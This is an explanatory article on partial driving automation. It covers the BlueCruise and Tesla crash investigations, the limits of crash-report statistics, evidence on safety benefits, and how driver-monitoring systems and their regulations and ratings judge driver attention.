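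At lower speeds, the same car can slow for a stopped vehicle, and at high speeds it can follow a moving car down to a halt. An owner who has watched it stop behind traffic hundreds of times could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it always stops for stopped cars.

According to Ford's manual, automatic emergency braking works up to the car's top speed. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at highway speed in the dark. This means that when Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on a highway at night, only they can be relied on to detect a stopped car.

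The owner also controls settings that a testing company would fix for its staff. She can switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. A separate function matches the car's speed to the posted limit, and she can leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

### The owner's job and the safety driver's

The owner and the safety driver share the task of watching, but almost everything around it differs.

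| | Owner of a Level 2 car | Safety driver at a company that manages the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anyone with a licence and access to the car | The company chooses, and can reject or remove people |
| Preparation | A manual, perhaps a demonstration at the dealer's | A course, tests and practice with a mentor |
| Purpose of the trip | To get somewhere | To supervise the car |
| Hours | Any length, at any time of night | Limited shifts with breaks |
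| Second person | Nobody with a duty to watch | Sometimes a colleague |
| Breaking the rules | Alerts from the car, and occasionally the police | A supervisor can review video and dismiss the driver |
| New software | May arrive overnight | The company can explain the changes before the next shift |
| When to engage the system | The owner decides | The test plan decides |

The owner has the advantage in the last row because she can drive by hand whenever the weather or traffic worries her. She also keeps using her driving skills, and her car's crash-avoidance systems are normally on, whereas Volvo's were off in the Uber car. However, she has legitimate reasons to look away that a safety driver lacks, such as finding a charging station, and nobody checks whether she is sober or has slept.

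Instructing drivers to supervise does little to keep them attentive. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using systems that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Other research it cites found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. Smoother systems therefore appear to be harder to supervise.

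### Google's trial on its own employees

Google tried a highway system on its employees several years before BlueCruise existed. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the company's own account, dates the trial to autumn 2012. Volunteers from outside the project used self-driving Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

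The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they broke their promise to watch the road. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Business Insider reports John Krafcik as saying that Google ended its driver-assistance project, which he dated to 2013, after an employee fell asleep while the car was travelling at about 55 mph. Krafcik later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. According to a Reuters report quoted by the design magazine Core77, footage from the project also showed people putting on make-up and using their phones, and Krafcik said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

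Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over. Waymo says Google also chose this approach because such cars could serve people who cannot drive.

The account is anecdotal and doesn't say how many people took part or how often they looked away. Google was also developing driverless cars, so it benefited from the belief that partly automated cars don't work. Still, these volunteers had more reason to pay attention than an ordinary owner does, since their employer owned the car and was recording them. Google itself still needed safety drivers while it tested its cars.

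### Williston and Culver City

Carmakers continued with partial automation. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across the highway. The car's driver died, in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Tesla had not designed Autopilot, its Level 2 system, to recognise traffic crossing the car's path, and neither the car nor its driver braked. The driver could have seen the lorry for roughly ten seconds, but investigators could not establish what he was looking at.

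Autopilot measured the force of the driver's hands on the wheel to estimate whether he was paying attention. According to the NTSB, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes he used it on that trip, or about 1% of the time. Tesla told drivers to use the system on highways with entrance and exit ramps, but the car did not prevent him from using it on a road with junctions.

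In Culver City, California, in January 2018, another Model S on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes, revealing a fire engine parked at the scene of an earlier crash. Autopilot registered the lane ahead as clear, so the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The collision warning came about half a second before impact, and emergency braking did not activate. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for more than three and a half minutes, which Autopilot's design allowed.

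After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better measure of driver attention than force on the steering wheel, and to prevent their systems from working on roads they were not designed for. Tesla was still dealing with driver attention in 2023, when it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Ford was not among the six, but its BlueCruise system tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways.

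### The BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably more than three times the legal limit, and investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

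The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in plain sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Hard braking had to begin about 2.4 seconds before impact, according to the formula for the last moment to brake, *v*/(2*a*). An attentive driver would have had more than nine seconds to recognise the danger and react. He might have needed several of those seconds, because a car seen from far behind at night looks much the same whether it is moving or not. But another motorist had just come upon the Honda and changed lanes in time.

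The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car alerted him for looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software defined distraction as more than five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classified him as attentive until impact, although he had spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen.

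The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., on a stretch of Interstate 95 with roadworks and a 45 mph limit. A Ford Mach-E travelling hands-free at 72 mph hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. The Ford's sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The software requested a warning in the final 0.2 seconds and never requested braking.

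The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. The eye-tracking camera recorded her as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds. But a photograph from the same camera shows her holding what appears to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone there. The software consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

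Her speed also took away most of the time she had to react. Given the curve of the road, she could have seen the Hyundai clearly for about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. To brake in time, she would have had to start within about 2.7 seconds of it coming into view at the higher speed, or 6.5 seconds at the lower, and a car that swerved in front of her may have blocked her view for part of that time. BlueCruise works without restrictions in roadworks unless the lanes close or become too narrow. Its function for following speed limits was evidently off, and even if it had been on, its most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph.

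The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio case, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as one in the Philadelphia case. The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding. It also asked Ford to make the camera system count repeated short glances and recognise a phone held in front of the driver's face. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, which the department's existing policy on automated vehicles does not cover.

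Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report on the website of the Oregon television station KTVZ. That may be accurate, but these crashes could happen without any failure because Ford relied on the driver to avoid stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed. Shepardson reports for Reuters that Ford also pointed to the Philadelphia driver's drinking and promised to take the recommendations seriously. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

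Standard 127, the American emergency-braking rule, would not have required a car to avoid either collision, because above 62 mph it requires only that the brakes activate. Braking could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

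### Why crash counts are not crash rates

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with Level 2 systems. As the NTSB describes it, the order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had five days after learning of a crash to report it.

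From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers reported 99 and 60, and Ford reported 35. It would be wrong to conclude that Tesla's system is 70 times as dangerous as Ford's. The number of reports depends on several things:

reports = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes that the manufacturer learns about

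The table shows, with invented numbers, how the comparison can mislead.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 4 billion | 200 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crashes | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 15% |
| Reports | 1,900 | 30 |

Maker A files 63 times as many reports as maker B, although its cars crash half as often per mile.

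Manufacturers differ widely in how much they know about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and 83% of its crash reports list that data as the source. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB called. Both crashes were fatal, so Ford has probably missed many less serious ones.

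The order also does not make manufacturers publish how far people drive with their systems on, so nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate per mile. A crash report does not establish that the system caused the crash, either. The system may have been on when another car hit the Tesla from behind, or the driver may have switched it off 20 seconds before the crash.

Redactions limit what the public can learn from individual crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school-board member. Tesla's report lists driver assistance as engaged, with details blacked out. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem in the federal records of three further deaths.

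### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

Unlike BlueCruise, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA has been investigating two aspects of the system.

NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, in conditions such as fog, sun glare and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com, reports that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering more than 3.2 million cars. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla's software is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. NHTSA found evidence that the warning sometimes came too late or not at all, and that in some crashes FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never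 detected it.

According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgraded investigation means NHTSA has enough information to suspect a real and significant defect, but the agency has not yet found that one exists. It was reviewing nine crashes, and nearly all of the 55 documents on its investigation page were redacted or were requests from Tesla for redaction.

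The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million cars and that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December. Many of the drivers said that the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla has responded that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Both statements can be true, and together they describe a silent failure, in which the car makes a mistake without alerting the driver who is supposed to correct it.

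### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Comparing similar cars with and without the system is a fairer test than counting reports. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims, did this for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. In an early bulletin, it reported "early evidence" that the system was preventing crashes, but called for more research into how.

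Later studies did not confirm this. IIHS (2024) summarises studies of Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and ProPILOT, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. BMW's partial automation also brought no statistically significant reduction beyond that from crash-avoidance features and adaptive cruise control.

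Claims data do not include the type of road or whether the system was on, so thousands of minor car-park collisions could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police reports from 17 states and counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance, those with warning and emergency braking had a 49% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes. The rate was 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT.

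The increase from 54% to 62% may not be due to lane-centring. It means 38 crashes where there would have been 46, a fall of about 17%, but the apparent benefit of ProPILOT was the same on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it. If they had it on for a fifth of their driving there, preventing every crash during that time would reduce the total by only 20%, so a 17% fall would require a nearly perfect system.

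Cicchino found that headlights were a more likely explanation. The Rogues with ProPILOT more often had the better headlights that came with a premium package, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. She could compare only lane-departure crashes for the BMWs, and found no significant effect.

Despite these results, partial automation could still have a moderate benefit or harm, which would be hard to detect if people use it for a small share of their driving. The cars studied are also old, and none were Teslas. But emergency braking, tested with similar methods, has repeatedly produced a large reduction, and lane-centring has not. The IIHS president, David Harkey, compares partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats, which is fair on the present evidence.

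### Tesla's comparison

In late 2025, Tesla claimed on its safety page that cars using FSD (Supervised) in North America drove roughly five million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Drivers may well assume that switching the system on accounts for this sevenfold difference.

The comparison mixes several effects, the first of which is the type of road. Suppose that all cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and that the system has no effect on crashes. If 90% of the system's miles are on highways, its crash rate will be 0.65 per million miles. An average driver who does 30% of her driving on highways will have a rate of 1.55, or 2.4 times as high. FSD also works in towns, so its real share of highway miles is probably below 90%, but it may still differ from the national share.

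The cars differ too. The average American car is more than 12 years old, and many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking, which cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. If the Teslas in the example crashed 30% less often for such reasons, the gap would grow to 3.4 times with no contribution from FSD. People who buy new electric cars also differ from the average driver in age, income and where they live.

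Drivers also choose when to use the system and when to turn it off. If an owner takes over because a junction looks difficult, that riskier part of the trip counts as manual driving. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds, so a crash six seconds after the driver took over would appear in NHTSA's count but not in Tesla's.

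Finally, Tesla's crash figures and the national figures may not cover the same crashes. Tesla's cars report automatically when an airbag or another restraint deploys. The national figures come largely from police reports and have to be adjusted to match.

Tesla also publishes figures for its own cars driven manually, and comparing against those removes much of the difference in vehicle age and equipment. But drivers still choose when to turn the system on, which can skew the comparison. A convincing study would compare the same owners on the same stretches of road, ideally with the system made available in randomly chosen weeks, and would count every crash in those weeks whether or not the system was on. Tesla has the data to attempt a similar study.

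The true effect of FSD on safety could still be positive, but a good result would reflect the car and its driver working together, so it would not show that the car is safe without the driver.

### Names and beliefs

Critics have long blamed Tesla's product names for persuading owners that they don't need to watch the road, but being able to take their hands off the wheel may persuade them more. The NTSB cites a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, in which the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. Users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were the most comfortable. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its name suggests less automation than Tesla's names do.

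California has acted against the names Tesla uses for its driver-assistance systems. In 2022 it passed a law that, according to Land Line, effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also brought a case against the company. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading, but gave Tesla time to make changes before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would avoid the suspension.

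Accurate names for driver-assistance systems are useful, especially to people who have just bought or rented a car. They will probably help experienced owners less. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in the Level 2 crashes it had investigated earlier. Drivers learn what to expect from months of trips on which nothing goes wrong, and a system's name is weak evidence against that experience.

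### The Benavides verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility between an owner and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

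Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, the weakness investigators had identified after Williston. McGee accepted that he was at fault but testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

On 1 August 2025, the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. As a civil jury, it could blame the driver and still hold Tesla liable for what its design had allowed him to do, whereas prosecutors in the Tempe case had charged only the person in the driver's seat.

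Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. The verdict does not bind other courts, and it concerned a 2019 car whose driver was overriding part of the system, so it settles little about FSD. But it does show that a manufacturer that warns owners to stay attentive may still have to pay when one of them doesn't.

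## Monitoring the person behind the wheel

Telling drivers to watch the road does not keep them watching, so cars with partial automation use a driver monitoring system, which estimates from cabin sensors whether the driver is attentive. The sensors can measure where the driver's hands are, which way the head and eyes point, and whether the eyes are open. The software has to infer from these measurements whether the driver would brake for a hazard such as a van stopped just past a bend.

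### Hands, head and eyes

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. It is cheap because power steering already needs a torque sensor. But a driver who rests a hand lightly on the wheel and lets it turn applies almost no force, so the car may warn her even though she is paying attention. A weight hung on one side of the wheel applies a steady force even when nobody is paying attention. In the test procedure from IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a driver straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the wheel and holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. To pass, the car must still raise an alert within 15 seconds.

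Some cars have electrodes in the rim of the steering wheel that detect a nearby hand by its effect on an electric field. A light touch is enough, so attentive drivers get fewer needless warnings than with sensors that measure steering torque, and an ordinary weight attached to the wheel is less likely to register as a hand. But with either kind of sensor, a driver can avoid a warning by keeping one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in the other.

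A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Small infrared lamps light her face so the camera can work at night without dazzling her. The software finds her eyes, nose and mouth and determines which way her head is turned. It then estimates where she is looking from the position of each pupil relative to the lamp's reflection on the eye. It can also track her eyelids, since long or frequent closures suggest drowsiness.

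Some sunglasses block infrared light, strong sunlight can wash out the image, and a cap or a raised arm can hide the eyes. The software may then rely on the direction of the head, which misses a driver who faces forward and lowers only her eyes. IIHS therefore has the driver first look down at the centre of the steering wheel without moving her head, and then lower her head as well. Testers also cover the camera with foil and drape thin cloth over the driver's face to see whether the automation stays on when the camera cannot monitor the driver.

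Gaze direction does not show what someone is looking at. A phone held 60 cm from the eyes and 10 cm below eye level is only about 9 degrees below the horizon, close to the angle at which a driver looks at the road just ahead. This is how the Ford driver in the Philadelphia crash could apparently hold a phone at the top of the wheel while the software recorded her as watching the road.

### From gaze to a warning

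The software first classifies the driver's gaze at each moment as on or off the road. The classification has to allow for glances that driving requires, such as checking the mirrors before changing lanes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for partial automation, lets manufacturers specify which areas are relevant to driving and when, but does not let them include the dashboard.

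The software then has to add up the time the driver spends looking away. The simplest way is a timer that starts when the driver looks away and resets when she looks back. The Ford in the San Antonio crash used a timer like this, which allowed five seconds of looking away and reset after a 0.2-second glance at the road.

An attention buffer handles repeated glances away from the road better. Suppose the buffer holds two seconds, drains while the driver looks away, and refills at the same rate while she looks at the road. The car warns her when the buffer is empty. The table applies both methods to the San Antonio driver's last five seconds, assuming his buffer started full.

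| Where he looked | For how long | Timer at the end | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | Reset | 1.0 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty after 1.0 s; the car warns him |
| Road | 0.4 s | Reset | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty again |
| Road | 0.2 s | Reset | 0.2 s |

The timer never gets near five seconds. The buffer runs out and triggers a warning 2.2 seconds before impact, slightly too late for hard braking to stop the car in time. If the driver had braked hard one second after the warning, he would still have hit the Honda, but at about 53 mph instead of 75.

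A small buffer also produces more warnings that drivers consider needless, for instance when someone takes 2.1 seconds to read a navigation screen on an empty road. Some evidence supports a limit of about two seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving which found that glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving.

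Regulation 171 also sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest look at the road that can count as renewed attention. It requires manufacturers to use a longer time when the situation calls for it, and to have a strategy for repeated short glances away. A timer like Ford's would meet the 0.2-second minimum but would need an additional measure to deal with a driver like the one in San Antonio.

### Eighteen seconds at 100 km/h

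Suppose a driver using partial automation at 100 km/h looks down at her phone and does not look up. The table gives the latest time the original text of Regulation 171 allows for each response. The 8-second and 13-second deadlines are each counted from the previous step, while the 18-second deadline is counted from the stronger request at 8 seconds. The later times therefore assume the car makes each request as late as the rule allows.

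| Time since she looked down | Distance covered | What the car must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 139 m | Asked her to look at the road, normally with a visual message and a sound or vibration |
| 8 s | 222 m | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 361 m | Told her to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 s | 500 m | Begun to respond as if she were incapacitated, by bringing itself to a stop |

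The car may therefore travel half a kilometre before it starts to stop, although a manufacturer can make the system act sooner or skip stages. Even the first request comes too late for many hazards. If the driver is braking fully one second after that request, and she must brake at least 2.0 seconds before impact to avoid a crash, the request helps her stop in time only if the obstacle was at least 8 seconds, or 222 metres, away when she looked down.

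The deadlines for hands are looser. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with her hands off it, or ten seconds if it can confirm that she has not looked away. It must strengthen the prompt within another ten seconds and begin stopping within ten seconds after that. A driver who watches the road but ignores every prompt could therefore go half a minute without touching the wheel before the car begins to stop.

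IIHS lets drivers look away for longer than the UN does before the car must alert them. For a good rating, a car must give two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver looking down and taking her hands off the wheel. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind of alert or start slowing down. To get full marks for its emergency procedures, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent the driver from using the automation again on that drive.

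Cars have varied greatly in how they respond to an unresponsive driver. Grover, Avery and Tough, in *An Assessement Approach to Assisted Driving Systems*, tested ten cars on sale in late 2018. When the driver stayed inactive, five stopped in their lane and five stopped steering. A car that stops steering because its driver is asleep will leave the road. IIHS requires the car to keep steering until the driver has taken control, and only then to lock the driver out of the assistance system.

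The lockout is meant to deter drivers who would otherwise put up with alerts to keep using their phones. Regulation 171 requires it only after the car has begun more than one emergency response on the same drive, while IIHS expects it after the first. In both cases, restarting the car clears the lockout.

### Monitoring someone who is driving by hand

Distraction also causes crashes when a person is driving by hand, with no automation to supervise. The European Union has required new models to have a distraction warning since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), and extended the requirement to all new cars two years later. The UN adopted an international version in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

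The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Manufacturers can add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. "Down" means more than 30 degrees below eye level. By default, this zone leaves out the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The definition of distraction therefore covers looking at a phone in one's lap but not at one held up against the windscreen.

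The driver can switch off the warning, but it comes back on each time the car starts. An approval body needs only one test driver to check the system, and by default that driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. A camera that works poorly when the driver wears glasses could therefore pass the check and then work poorly for many buyers.

The rule lets the distraction warning turn itself off when partial automation with its own monitoring is active. In a car that only just meets both this rule and Regulation 171, a driver who looks into her lap at 100 km/h gets a warning after 3.5 seconds if she is steering and after 5 seconds if the car is steering. She probably needs an earlier warning when the car is steering, because when she looks up she also has to work out what it is doing. The argument for the longer limit is that lane-centring keeps the car from drifting while she looks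 away. Regulation 171 is stricter about where drivers look, because it covers looking away in any direction that isn't relevant to driving.

A car can also use the driver's gaze to time its crash warnings. A driver who is looking ahead has probably seen the hazard and is about to brake, while one who is looking at her lap probably hasn't. A predicted collision is therefore more likely to be a real emergency when the driver is looking down. Suppose one predicted collision in 1,000 is real when drivers are watching the road, and one in 100 when they are not. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the earlier emergency-braking example, the share of warnings that are correct rises from about 50% for attentive drivers to 91% for inattentive ones. The car can then warn an inattentive driver a second or so earlier without annoying attentive ones.

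### Permission to keep the automation on

Under Regulation 171, a partial automation system cannot start unless it can check the driver for signs of disengagement. If it temporarily loses track of the driver's eyes, it must keep the car in its lane and delay any lane change.

The original text of UN R171 left its section on hands-off driving blank. The first major set of amendments allowed cars to begin manoeuvres by themselves and to skip asking the driver to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The amendments took effect in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

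In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed broader rules for assisted driving. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that these rules let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the UN adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026.

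A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would also let cars skip hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. A later draft defines these roads as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between the two directions of traffic, and no junctions or crossings at the same level as the road. This definition would include many dual carriageways that are not legally motorways.

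During the negotiations, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres begun by the car could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments increase reliance on the camera, because a car that no longer requires hands on the wheel depends almost entirely on its estimate of where the driver is looking.

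### What the ratings reward

No federal rule in the United States requires partial automation systems to monitor the driver, so consumer ratings fill some of the gap. In its first ratings, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The IIHS ratings page still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026.

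IIHS gives demerit points in seven categories and rates each system on the total. Up to 9 points is good, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and 50 or more is poor. The table shows the points for four systems, calculated from their published ratings.

| Category | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 15 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
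| Attention reminders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Emergency procedures | 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Lane changes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Moving off after a stop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharing the steering | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Seat belts and crash avoidance | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 21 | 46 | 73 | 110 |
| Rating | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Poor |

The overall ratings are a weak guide to how well each car monitors its driver. None of the 14 systems was rated good for driver monitoring, and only Ford's two were rated acceptable. One of them, BlueCruise, was still rated poor overall, mainly because of its score in the category for seat belts and crash avoidance, which includes whether drivers can use the automation with emergency braking switched off. With full marks in that category, it would have scored 23 and been rated acceptable overall.

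BlueCruise was also the system that classified the San Antonio driver as attentive until impact. The IIHS gaze tests check whether the car responds when a driver looks steadily down for up to 15 seconds. They do not include quick glances back and forth or a phone held in line with the road, so a system can do well in these tests and still miss common kinds of distraction.

Euro NCAP left driver assistance out of its star ratings when it published *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018), because it was still learning how the systems worked. Its 2026 protocols give credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head continuously, detecting signs of impairment, and making crash-avoidance systems more sensitive when the driver is inattentive. Euro NCAP also adds up short glances away from the road, and treats a driver as distracted if they have looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds. Five seconds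 like the San Antonio driver's would count as four seconds toward that limit.

### Tesla's recall and the return of the phone

For years Tesla judged drivers' attention mainly by torque on the steering wheel, and in 2021 it began using the camera above the mirror to monitor them. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy, a software update, made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

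NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024 because cars that had received the update were still crashing and the agency's own first tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes do not prove that the update had no effect, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after the update, and how closely they watched the road. IIHS's ratings do not show the update's effect either, because IIHS tested Tesla software from before the recall.

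From 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving monitored drivers mainly by camera and stopped requiring force on the wheel while it could confirm that the driver was looking ahead. Gaze is a better measure of attention than force on the wheel, so the change is reasonable as long as the system strictly limits looking away.

In December 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version of the company's software would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Texting at the wheel is illegal in most American states, even if the software allows it. Regulation 171, by contrast, requires systems to discourage drivers from doing anything that is prohibited when driving by hand.

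Relaxing the limits in light traffic assumes that the software can detect when supervision is unnecessary. The software can allow longer glances away from the road when it detects no hazard, but the driver is there for the hazards it fails to detect. If the sensors miss a stopped car, the software treats the lane as empty and still allows the longer glance.

### Whether alerts restore attention

Drivers respond to alerts. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and alerts escalated less often after the first week.

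This could mean the drivers had become more attentive, but they had also learned how to prevent the warnings. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough to register. The researchers found that drivers learned to fit other activities around the reminders. The group was small, and warnings from a torque-based system are unusually easy to prevent, so these figures may not apply to cars that track the driver's eyes.

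When a camera monitors the driver, the amount of attention the system can require depends on how its software counts time spent looking away from the road. If a five-second timer resets after a 0.2-second glance at the road, a driver could watch the road less than 4% of the time and never get an alert. A buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills at the same rate while the driver looks at the road requires watching the road about half the time over a long drive. Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds looking away in 30 raises that to about two-thirds.

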